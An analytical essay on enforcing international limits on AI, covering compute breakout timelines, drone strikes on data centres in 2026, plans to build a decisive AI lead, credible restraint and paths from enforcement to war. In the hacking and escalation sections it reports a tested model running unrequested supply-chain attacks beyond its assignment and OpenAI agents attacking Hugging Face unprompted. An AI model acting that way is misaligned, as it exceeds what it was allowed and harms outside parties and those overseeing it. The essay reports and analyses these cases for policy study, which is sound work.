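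| 100,000 | 7 hours | 15 minutes | 29 days |

A government with 100,000 chips could break the limit of 10^24 operations in several hours. No other government could detect the run, decide what to do and act in that time, so enforcement has to begin when somebody assembles a large cluster without letting inspectors in. A run of 10^26 operations would take the same cluster a month, which might be long enough for a cyberattack but not for sanctions.

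The cluster of 1,000 chips is perhaps the hardest case, because it could break the limit in a month and still fit inside an ordinary industrial building. Someone could also try to link 100 legal sets of 16 chips. If the sets worked together perfectly, they would reach 10^24 operations in about 18 days, but slow connections between the sites would make it take considerably longer.

The threefold figure is uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Across that range, the 16-chip run in the table would take between 12 days and 10 months. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year,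 at which the run would take 28 days.

All of these figures may exaggerate the danger from very small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain comes from methods that help large training runs far more than small ones. MIRI's proposed ban on research is also meant to slow these gains, but that depends on whether governments could enforce it. Scher and colleagues still expect progress before any agreement takes effect, so a model trained at the limit would by then be more capable, possibly much more capable, than today's models of that size.

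The calculation makes a breakout look faster than it would be. It starts when the chips are running, so it leaves out the time needed to buy them, connect the power and gather data. For a large cluster this preparation can take many months, and outsiders can see much of it. The calculation also leaves out failed runs, smaller experiments and the chips needed to run many copies of the finished model.

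Other omissions make a project look slower than it could be. It could start from a stolen or published model instead of training one from scratch, and newer chips are faster than the H100. The table shows only how soon a state could break the legal limit, which may be long before it has anything dangerous.

### Data centres under attack in 2026

Until this year, there was little experience of what bombing a data centre achieves. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit Gulf facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. According to Zawya's *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, this was the first time military action had disrupted a big American technology company's data centre.

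AWS confirmed that drones directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that another came down near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water used to put out fires caused more damage. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported AWS's first estimate that restoring power and connections would take at least a day. On 30 April, a date given in Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*, AWS said both regions still could not support customers' applications. Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will 'take several months'* reported that full recovery in the Emirates would take several months.

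By mid-September AWS had said in a status update that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three zones in the Emirates, according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. A zone is a group of data centres that can take over if another zone fails. The damage in Bahrain had affected more than one zone, including a second that went down in April, and this was more than the backup system could handle. AWS said its next report on Bahrain would come in early 2027.

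More than six months after the strikes, more than 130 computing services remained disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and AWS had restored only five at each, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere before the second zone failed, so their losses were much smaller than the damage to the buildings. AWS said it had no ways left to recover the data of customers who had not moved.

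In October Ukraine attacked data centres in Russia, after Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones. Within four days, drones hit three of the six data centres belonging to Yandex, a technology company that develops its own AI models. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Yandex confirmed the complete shutdown of its Vladimir site. Yandex also shut down its Sasovo site and lost part of the one in Kaluga. Most experts thought repairs could take months or years, according to The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, and one activist said the attacks had set Russia far behind in the AI race.

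Yandex says it recovered faster than that. Its main services were back by the end of October, and it opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). The company recovered 97.16 per cent of the affected customer data, and the rest is permanently lost. Customers who had turned on Yandex's backup tools beforehand reported no losses, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*.

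Two of the attacked sites housed the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train its language models. Yandex said that all three had survived, that it had moved them to safer places and that they would resume training models (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026). A source quoted by Meduza said the machines do not depend on one another, so Yandex can presumably restart them separately (*Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site*, 2026). No outsider appears to have checked these claims, and Yandex has reason to play down the damage. The machines are also several years old and tiny compared with a frontier cluster, which nobody could move by lorry in a week or two.

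Two companies are a small sample, and they had different incentives. AWS could send its Gulf customers to data centres on other continents, and had little reason to hurry repairs in a region still at war. Yandex had to rebuild inside Russia because millions of Russians relied on it daily. A government that considered its AI project vital would probably behave more like Yandex.

Neither Iran nor Ukraine was trying to enforce a limit on AI. Iran was retaliating, and President Zelensky called the Kaluga strike "our tit-for-tat response" in *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). Iran later added a demand when the speaker of its parliament warned Gulf governments in October to give no money, land or energy to AI companies he accused of aiding attacks on Iran, or "face our enforcement".

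So far the Gulf states have mostly kept building. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found no broad halt in more than $100 billion of major projects, despite fighting and much higher insurance costs. The attacks may more easily deter new commitments. OpenAI had not signed a lease for its part of a huge AI campus in the Emirates by September, though people familiar with the matter did not attribute the delay to the attacks.

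### Why the damage may not last

An AI project consists of a trained model, the chips that train and run it, the buildings that hold the chips, and the people who know how to do the work. Bombs are effective against the buildings, but their effect on the model, the chips and the people depends on what the state did before the attack.

The trained model is the easiest part of the project to save from an attack. A model with a trillion weights, the numbers that training produces, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. If the developers keep copies elsewhere, destroying the data centre erases only the work done since the last saved version. Once training is finished, the attacker has to find every copy to eliminate the model. The state still needs chips to run it, but can use any that survive.

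Owners can also respond to a first attack by making the next one harder. After the Iranian strikes, the Emirates began to consider spreading its planned AI campus over several places and putting parts of it underground. The American software company Oracle is reluctant to disclose where its new Gulf data centres are because, as one of its executives said in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), "We don't want any bad actors to somehow figure it out". However, frontier training works best when the chips sit close together, and building underground adds greatly to the cost.

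An attacker can do the most lasting harm to an AI data centre by destroying its chips. AI data centres cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, largely because of the chips inside. Whether the owner can replace them depends on who will sell to it. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that Russian AI companies were already struggling to obtain chips and electricity before October, so any chips lost there are hard to replace. A company with money and access to suppliers could rebuild much faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had set up a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days, using an existing factory.

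The comparison with nuclear programmes shows where an AI project is more fragile and where it is tougher.

| | Reactor | Centrifuge plant | AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker has to destroy | One large structure | Thousands of machines, possibly at several sites | Thousands of chips, possibly at several sites |
| How the state can replace it | Slowly, and often only with foreign help | With its own workshops, once it has mastered the design | By buying chips, or making them if it is one of the few that can |
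| What may survive from earlier work | Plutonium, if the state has already separated it | Enriched uranium | The trained model, in any number of copies |

Syria did not rebuild its reactor, while Iran still has centrifuges and much of its enriched uranium after two bombing campaigns. Like a centrifuge plant, an AI project has many small parts, but its chips would be harder to replace, because Iran could make centrifuges at home and hardly any country can make advanced AI chips. A trained model is harder to eliminate than enriched uranium. A state can hide either one, but it can also copy the model. In all three cases, the engineers who survive remember what they learned.

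This suggests that an attack would do the most lasting damage early in a project, against a state that cannot buy more chips. If a coalition already controlled the chip supply, it could set a small country back by years by bombing a large unmonitored cluster there. If the United States attacked China's data centres, or China attacked America's, the victim would have a large stock of other chips to use and would probably lose only months.

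### What AI hacking changes

Hacking could achieve some of what drones could with less risk to human life, and AI systems are getting much better at it. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates new models, tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, by tampering with software from the targets' supplier. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3 per cent.

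Those attacks were simulated, so they do not show that Astra could get into a closely guarded laboratory. Still, a saboteur with such a system would need fewer expert hackers, and more governments could attempt sabotage that once took the skills behind Stuxnet. The test also gives governments a reason to hesitate, because if an AI agent went beyond the forbidden project and broke into a hospital or a power company, the victim would have trouble believing that the attack was meant only to enforce a limit.

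Defenders can use the same skills to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems first. They may gain more than attackers do, because the best models are not equally available to everyone. OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities, and the released version refuses advanced hacking requests. A government working closely with the leading laboratory could protect it with tools its rivals do not have. States that have fallen behind have the most reason to sabotage the leader, but they would be attacking with weaker tools, and their chances of success would shrink as the gap grew. They could close much of that gap by stealing the leader's model, but they would then have less need to sabotage it.

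## Building up superior power in order to enforce limits

Some people propose that a company, a state or a group of allies gather enough chips, money, factories and weapons to get well ahead in AI, and then forbid others to build dangerous AI. A state with a large enough lead could break into other laboratories while protecting its own from sabotage. The plan would not require a treaty at the start, and a large enough lead would make rivals' consent unnecessary later. The United States had a comparable lead in atomic bombs until 1949 and never used it to impose a ban, but advocates of the AI plan expect a much larger advantage.

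### Three versions of the plan

Before he argued for a treaty, Yudkowsky wrote about a "pivotal act", something the first people to build a powerful AI could do with it to stop anyone else from destroying the world with theirs. His best-known example, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), is an AI that builds microscopic machines to melt every graphics processor on Earth. He used it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, and did not recommend that particular act. He doubted that anyone could make such an AI safe on the first attempt. Melting the world's chips would not be coercion, because it involves no demand, but a team known to have this ability could threaten to use it.

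Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The allies would secure the chip supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, they would use AI "to achieve robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits as the carrot. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too preferred accepting the offer to competing with a stronger coalition.

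The carrot was conditional on support for the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. For China's leaders, this would be a much larger demand than a limit on AI, because promoting democracy threatens their own rule. Bertrand Russell's ultimatum to the Soviet Union had the same weakness, because he privately hoped it would also get rid of communism.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the main role to the US government in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI that does AI research to turn a small lead into a huge one, and he compares a lead of a year or two in superintelligence to the advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. The government would take charge of the leading project, protect its secrets and offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for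 a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. China would have to concede less than under the entente, but the United States would make the offer when it had the least need to keep its promises.

### What Amodei has argued since

In January 2026 Amodei still wanted democracies to outpace autocracies, partly by controlling chip exports to China, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. His condition, which The Decoder calls his central demand, was that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

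By September, Amodei wanted the leading companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe, and outside evaluators working inside the companies would check that they did. Democracies would coordinate their pace with one another and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments too.

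This plan still depends on a lead, because the size of the lead limits how far the democracies can slow down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's warning that if Chinese projects pulled ahead, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies". ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China only six to seven months behind. If American companies progressed at half China's speed, a lead of 6.5 months would last 13 months. They would gain 6.5 months of extra time, which is less than the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for.

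The lead may last longer than this, because Chinese laboratories learn a lot by following American ones. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would probably slow down too.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because Amodei thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and wanted the US to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In 2024 the lead was supposed to make adversaries accept a bargain, whereas in these essays it mainly provides time for safety work.

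China may not see much difference. After the September essay, the state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in technology, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### Threatening with weapons or with the AI itself

A leader could threaten a rival with weapons that its AI had helped to invent, or with the AI itself. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, mention new "wonder weapons", devastating cyberattacks and very skilful foreign influence campaigns as possible products of advanced AI. A threat to use such weapons would work much like older military threats, because the leader could test them in public, aim them at a single data centre and stop when the rival complied.

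A threat to deploy the AI itself is much stranger if it comes from someone who thinks that deployment could kill everyone. Let x be the chance, in the leader's own estimate, that deploying its AI would cause human extinction. Let B be what the leader gains if it dominates its rival instead, and L what it loses in an extinction. If the alternative is that nothing changes, the leader will carry out the threat only if

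(1 − x)·B > x·L

With B = 10 and L = 100, x must be below about 9 per cent. A leader that demands a limit because it estimates the danger at 50 per cent would be threatening to do something it considers far worse than being refused. Its rival will have heard its warnings and so has good reason to think it is bluffing.

The threat is easier to believe if the rival is about to deploy its own AI. Suppose the leader thinks the rival's AI has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone and its own has a 50 per cent chance. Letting the rival go ahead then has an expected loss of 90. Deploying first has an expected loss of 50 and an expected gain from dominance of 5, for a net loss of 45, so the leader would deploy. But the rival may well trust its own engineers more, and would then have the same reason to deploy before the leader does.

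This is a threat of shared ruin, like Schelling's threats that leave something to chance, but a leader would find it harder to keep the risk small. Putting nuclear forces on alert creates a risk that ends when they stand down, but an AI that has copied itself onto computers around the world may be impossible to recall.

Rivals would also react differently to the threat. A government that shared the leader's fears might give in to avoid extinction, but one that thought the danger exaggerated would fear only American or Chinese dominance and might speed up its own project. In either case, the leader could not make the threat until it had a system worth deploying, and by then it would already have taken much of the risk that the limit was supposed to prevent.

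### Outgrowing everyone else

A state could in theory gain a decisive strategic advantage without fighting. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether the leading country could do so by becoming far richer than all the others.

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. Forethought's argument depends on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. This might happen if AI systems and robots could build more AI systems and robots. Suppose two economies each start at size 1, but the leader starts a year before the follower. Each economy's annual growth rate is 25 per cent multiplied by its size, so an economy of size 4 is growing at 100 per cent.

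| Years since the leader began | Size of the leader | Size of the follower | Leader's size relative to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 3.9 | 40 | 3.6 | 11 times |

If both had grown at a steady 25 per cent a year, a one-year head start would have left the leader permanently about a quarter larger. In the table, almost all of the gap opens in the last few months. Under the formula, the leader becomes infinitely large after four years, so shortages of energy, land or materials would have to slow its growth before then. The size of the gap depends on when that happens.

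Forethought concludes that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to, because technology usually spreads and followers can grow quickly by copying. When *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* was discussed on the forum LessWrong, one participant thought that keeping technology from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort. Another answered that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so if one country's technology were advancing a hundred times faster than normal, the others would not learn its secrets a hundred times faster.

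Tobias Sytsma of RAND, who models a leader and a follower in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, also finds that a lead can keep growing if better AI speeds up AI research. Sytsma points out that a follower whose models catch up in quality may still be far behind in using them and in having the data centres to run them.

Wealth on this scale would pay for many weapons, but it would not by itself make other governments obey. The American economy is already hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, and the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Forethought also leaves aside whether other countries would attack to keep the leader from getting further ahead, which matters a great deal if the leader has announced how it plans to use its power.

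### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

To impose its will on Russia or China, a leading state would have to limit their retaliation to damage it could bear. Patell and Guest doubt that this is possible. They cite Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), Mitre and colleagues (2025) and forthcoming work by Coates for the view that several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. The leading state would need to find its rival's submarines and mobile launchers, destroy nearly all of them before they could fire, and intercept the missiles fired by the rest. Meanwhile, the rival could build more missiles and improve its own defences with AI.

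A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose the rival has 600 warheads, about as many as China was thought to have in 2025. If the attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, about six survive. If missile defences then have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each survivor, the chance that at least one gets through is still about 45 per cent. To bring that below 1 per cent, the leader would have to reduce each warhead's chance of escaping both the attack and the defences to less than about one in 60,000.

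The calculation assumes that each warhead has to be stopped separately, which favours the rival. If a superintelligence could disable the system that sends launch orders, hundreds of warheads might fail together. This is probably the best argument that a lead could be decisive. But Fearon's point that nobody could test such an attack realistically still applies, and if the attacker misjudged it, several cities would be destroyed.

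However, enforcing a limit on AI requires less than world domination. A leader with much better hackers might keep disrupting a rival's training runs without interfering with its nuclear forces, and the rival would then have to decide whether an AI project was worth a nuclear war. The leader's advantage could then be useful without being decisive, since the rival's nuclear deterrent would still limit what else the leader could demand.

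### The chip supply as leverage

The strongest American advantage at present is probably in chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, while its research lead is only a few months. Stealing an American model could erase most of the research lead overnight but would not reduce the lead in compute.

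With more chips, a laboratory can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but its research speeds up less than proportionally. Parrack suggests that one leading American laboratory's 3.5-fold advantage in chips over a Chinese counterpart might make its research 1.9 times as fast. Chips also determine how much AI a country can put to work. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China used half a unit for research and an American laboratory used the same amount, China would have 0.5 units left for everything else and the United States would have 8.5, or 17 times as much.

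To use this advantage as leverage, the United States would have to attach a demand to it, such as by offering to sell China more chips if China accepted inspections and a cap on training. The export controls so far have come with no such demand. Amodei would keep the controls while seeking cooperation on safety, so he would not offer chips, which may be what China would most want in return for accepting a limit.

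He has reason to be reluctant, because if China bought one more unit of compute, the American advantage would fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, and the United States could not take the chips back if China later broke the deal. Chips with built-in locks might solve this, but Patell and Guest report that the necessary hardware could still take several years to develop. Renting out computing power would be easier to reverse, because the owner can cut off a customer at once, but a government that depended on rented chips would worry about being cut off.

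A threat to withhold chips also becomes weaker as the target learns to make its own. A leader that wants to trade chips for a limit would therefore do better to make the offer early, but Aschenbrenner's plan would delay the offer until the race was nearly won.

### Why a rival might not wait

The plan can work only if a rival does not act while the leader becomes strong enough to impose limits on it. In Fearon's model of preventive war, a state attacks when it expects its chance of winning to fall sharply, and this plan aims to cause such a fall. The rival therefore has a strong reason to act before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. The leader cannot avoid this by keeping its lead too small to threaten the rival, because a lead that small would not make the rival obey.

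A rival also cannot tell whether a leader that is buying chips and building weapons wants to enforce a safety limit or to dominate everyone, because both goals involve the same purchases. Even an honest leader might change its mind once it had won. Bauschard thinks that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack other American interests or disrupt the AI projects themselves. A war over Taiwan would endanger the factories that supply most of the leader's chips.

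In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the reason people want to race to build superintelligence is also a reason not to. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, rivals who realise this will be desperate to prevent it. According to the summary in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they conclude that a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, loss of control of AI and damage to liberal democracy. They see the situation as a problem of trust, in which each side would prefer that nobody built superintelligence if it could be sure the other would hold back. If they are right, money would do more good spent on inspections than on getting ahead.

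In 2022, AI researcher Andrew Critch made a related objection to pivotal acts, arguing that a laboratory that plans to shut down everyone else's AI by force will find it hard to cooperate with anyone. Such a plan gives other laboratories a reason to go faster and governments a reason to treat the planner as a danger. He thought a laboratory with powerful AI should instead help the rest of the world see the risks and regulate them, so that many institutions shared the work of stopping dangerous projects. This approach is slower and assumes there is time to persuade those institutions.

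Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against the race to build AGI, calls the entente plan "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's own security interests in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He expects whoever builds AGI to lose control of it, in which case it hardly matters who was ahead.

Advocates reply that the race exists whether or not anyone adopts their plan. In September, Donald Trump rejected calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). China is investing heavily. Aschenbrenner also argues that a close race is the most dangerous kind, because neither side can stop to fix a safety problem without risking falling behind. A country with a two-year lead could spend six months on safety and still be well ahead.

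That is a good reason for a state that is already racing to prefer a comfortable lead to a narrow one. But it does little to reassure the state that is behind, because a comfortable lead would also let the leading state give it orders. If China's leaders still see AI as a gradual competition, as Mazarr's sources suggest, they may let a substantial lead develop. But if the leading state announced that it would use its lead to forbid Chinese AI, it would give them reason to worry.

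### Whether the leader can promise restraint

A leading country could try to calm its rivals by promising not to abuse its power. Patell and Guest, of the research organisations GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examine whether the United States could make such a promise believable. They define "restraint" as the United States choosing not to threaten another country's survival even after it gains the power to do so, and "trampling" as using that power to destroy another country's independence.

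Two problems make the promise hard to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that how the United States behaves now, when other countries can hurt it, is weak evidence of how it would behave if they could not. A trillion-dollar fine might seem enormous now but trivial to a country that superintelligence had made many times richer.

The type-shift problem is that intentions change. Even if China trusted the president who made the promise, voters might elect another one before the United States had the power to break that promise. The same president might also become more ambitious once dominance was within reach. Nobody in government has ever held so much power, so officials' past behaviour is a poor guide to how they would use it.

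States often try to prove their intentions by accepting costs that a dishonest state would avoid. Patell and Guest sort these into four kinds.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken | Voters may not care, and other states may be too weak to punish it |
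| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Paying researchers to make AI obey published rules | An aggressive leader would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research | An aggressive leader would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | Chips deposited in another country | Dominance may be worth more than the deposit |

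Sunk costs, such as expensive gestures of goodwill, don't show that a leader is restrained, because an aggressive leader would, if anything, accept larger ones. Suppose the leader would lose 10 in a preventive war, and an aggressive leader would gain 100 by trampling its rival. A restrained leader would give up as much as 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 110, because it would also gain the 100 from trampling its rival.

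In Patell and Guest's model, tied hands can work only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain, which is 100 in the example. A damaged reputation is unlikely to be that large a penalty for a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

The promise can be much weaker if the rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would use it to trample the rival. Suppose the rival puts the harm from being trampled at 100 and the harm from a preventive war at 20. It should attack if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 per cent. If it puts the three probabilities at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, that chance is about 29 per cent, and it attacks. If American promises lower the last probability to 0.4, the chance falls to about 17 per cent, and it waits. The United States would only have to convince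 China that trampling was somewhat less likely than China had feared, even if China still did not think it harmless.

Patell and Guest suggest several modest steps that could add up to this. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published rules their models are trained to follow. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could take back some control over the use of force. The details of these steps would matter. For example, one bill that would have required the president to consult Congress about a "significant armed conflict" defined it as a combat operation lasting more than a week and involving members of the armed forces. That definition could exclude an attack by AI-designed weapons, which could be over in an hour without a soldier taking part.

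Their more speculative ideas would physically restrict the leader. The leader could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the leader attacked anyone. It could build "active shields", weapons that fire only in response to an attack. It could connect its military data centres to a switch that cuts their power if it strikes first. Rivals would have to be sure that nobody could fool these devices and that the leader had no other weapons hidden.

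They cite the "snapback" clause of the 2015 Iran deal as a partial precedent for an automatic penalty. Under the clause, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But the sanctions could fall only on Iran, and the United States faced no automatic penalty when it left the deal in 2018. The clause shows that strong states will design such penalties for a weaker one, which is less encouraging than a strong state accepting one for itself.

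This kind of restraint would also hinder enforcement. Patell and Guest want to reassure rivals that the leader will leave them alone, but the plan to build up power requires the leader to stop rivals' AI projects. An active shield could not fire at a forbidden data centre, and a model trained to respect sovereignty should refuse to hack one. The leader could make an exception for enforcing the AI limit, but someone would have to decide which attacks it covered, and if the leader decided, it could cover almost any attack.

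The promise of restraint would also have to last much longer. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may need reassurance only until it catches up in AI or gains some other advantage. A leader that bans its rivals from building advanced AI intends to keep them from catching up, so they would have to rely on its restraint for as long as the ban lasted.

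## How enforcement could escalate to war

A state might enforce an AI limit by attacking another country's servers. If the government there neither accepts the limit nor trusts the state enforcing it, it may blame the wrong country or retaliate more harshly than the attacker expected, and the attacker then has to decide how to respond. Some of the ways this could grow into a wider war have precedents in older disputes, while others depend on guesses about technology that nobody has built yet.

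### Sabotage blamed on the wrong state

Large training runs often fail even when nobody sabotages them. Meta counted 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, while it trained a Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. If engineers did find hostile code, investigators would have to work out who had planted it, and a country that had openly threatened to sabotage such projects would be the obvious suspect. Suppose Russia had planted the code in an American laboratory, but Washington blamed China and disabled Chinese servers. Beijing would see this as an unprovoked attack and might well retaliate.

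Doubtful accusations have contributed to war before. When the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour in February 1898, a naval inquiry blamed a mine, much of the press blamed Spain, and by the end of April the two countries were at war. A 1976 study by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that a fire inside the ship was the more likely cause. No mistaken accusation over hacking is known to have started a war, but in February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, some officials wrongly suspected Iraq of breaking into American military computers. The intruders were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli.

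AI agents may carry out an attack with no government behind it. Nobody asked the OpenAI agents to attack Hugging Face. If similar agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would find it hard to believe that Washington had not ordered the break-in. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about an AI-driven crisis. The players' priorities included the ability to analyse AI and cyber incidents quickly and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. Both would give a government an alternative to retaliating against its first suspect.

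Hacking between states has rarely led to fighting so far, perhaps because it has rarely done enough damage to be worth fighting over. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He identifies three characteristics that have confined most of them to tactical uses, and expects AI to change all three, though not equally. If sabotage became powerful enough to stop a superintelligence project, past responses to weaker attacks would be a poor guide to the victim's reaction.

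### Retaliation and unequal losses

Retaliation in kind is difficult when one side has much more compute than the other. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. Suppose the United States disabled half of China's. If China destroyed an equal number of chips in return, America would lose less than 6 per cent of its own. To make America lose half as well, China would have to destroy nine times as many chips as it lost. The two governments could sincerely disagree about which response was proportionate and which was an escalation.

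China might also have trouble reaching enough American data centres, and might attack chip plants, satellites or undersea cables instead. A chip plant takes years to replace, so attacking one would look like an attempt to cripple American industry permanently.

Russia and Ukraine have struck each other's data centres, but they were already at war. A closer precedent for strikes between nuclear-armed states is the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India struck sites in Pakistan after militants killed tourists in Kashmir, the exchange spread to air bases, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire after four days. Nuclear-armed governments can therefore stop an exchange of strikes, but neither India nor Pakistan was trying to take away a technology that the other thought would decide its survival.

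### A second strike on weaker evidence

The best-documented path to war begins with a strike that only partly succeeds. The target hides what is left, so the attacker has worse information when deciding what to do next. The Osirak raid led to a secret Iraqi nuclear programme. The strikes on Iran in June 2025 ended inspectors' access to the bombed sites, and a much larger war followed eight months later, though it had other causes too. Bad information also helped lead to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

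An AI project might follow the same course, although no one has bombed one to enforce a limit. Its government could move the surviving chips to several smaller sites, put the army in charge and drop safety tests to save time. The enforcer would then face a project that was harder to find and more likely to lose control of its AI.

### Striking before the window closes

Enforcement can also start a war when the target has not been attacked. In July 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets to make Japan stop expanding in Asia, and the freeze led to an oil embargo. Japan got most of its oil from America and had enough in reserve for perhaps two years. The American navy was also growing fast. Japan's leaders decided that waiting would only weaken Japan, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor.

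Withholding chips is less drastic than withholding oil, because a data centre can run its existing chips for years while a navy uses up its oil. The American restrictions on chip exports to China, which began in 2022, have not provoked a war. But if the restrictions came with a permanent ban on advanced AI, they might look more like the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941.

A state could also run out of time because its rival was close to finishing a model, securing its laboratories against hackers, or moving its data centres underground. Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely and doubts that American laboratories can keep their technical work from Chinese spies, which should reduce the risk of a surprise. But he points out that if Chinese sceptics of today's methods are wrong, China may have spent its effort on other designs. Its leaders could then see the danger late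 and have little time to consider anything except force.

In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, urged the United States to prepare for extreme measures, including strikes on data centres, against a Chinese project on the verge of AGI. He also wanted planners to consider the risk of a general war. His advice is not government policy, but it shows that such a strike has serious advocates.

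### Taiwan

A dispute over AI could spread to Taiwan because TSMC makes most of its chips on the island. China could blockade Taiwan to cut off America's chip supply, American warships could escort cargo ships through the blockade, and one side could open fire. China already has limited access to the best chips, so it would lose less of its AI industry than America if the plants stopped. China would gain less from capturing the plants, since they need foreign machines, materials and engineers to keep running.

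There have been several crises over Taiwan. In 1958 China shelled the Taiwanese-held island of Kinmen, the US Navy escorted supply convoys, and American commanders prepared plans for nuclear strikes on the mainland. The crisis ended without a wider war. None of these crises was about chips, so the link with AI is conjecture.

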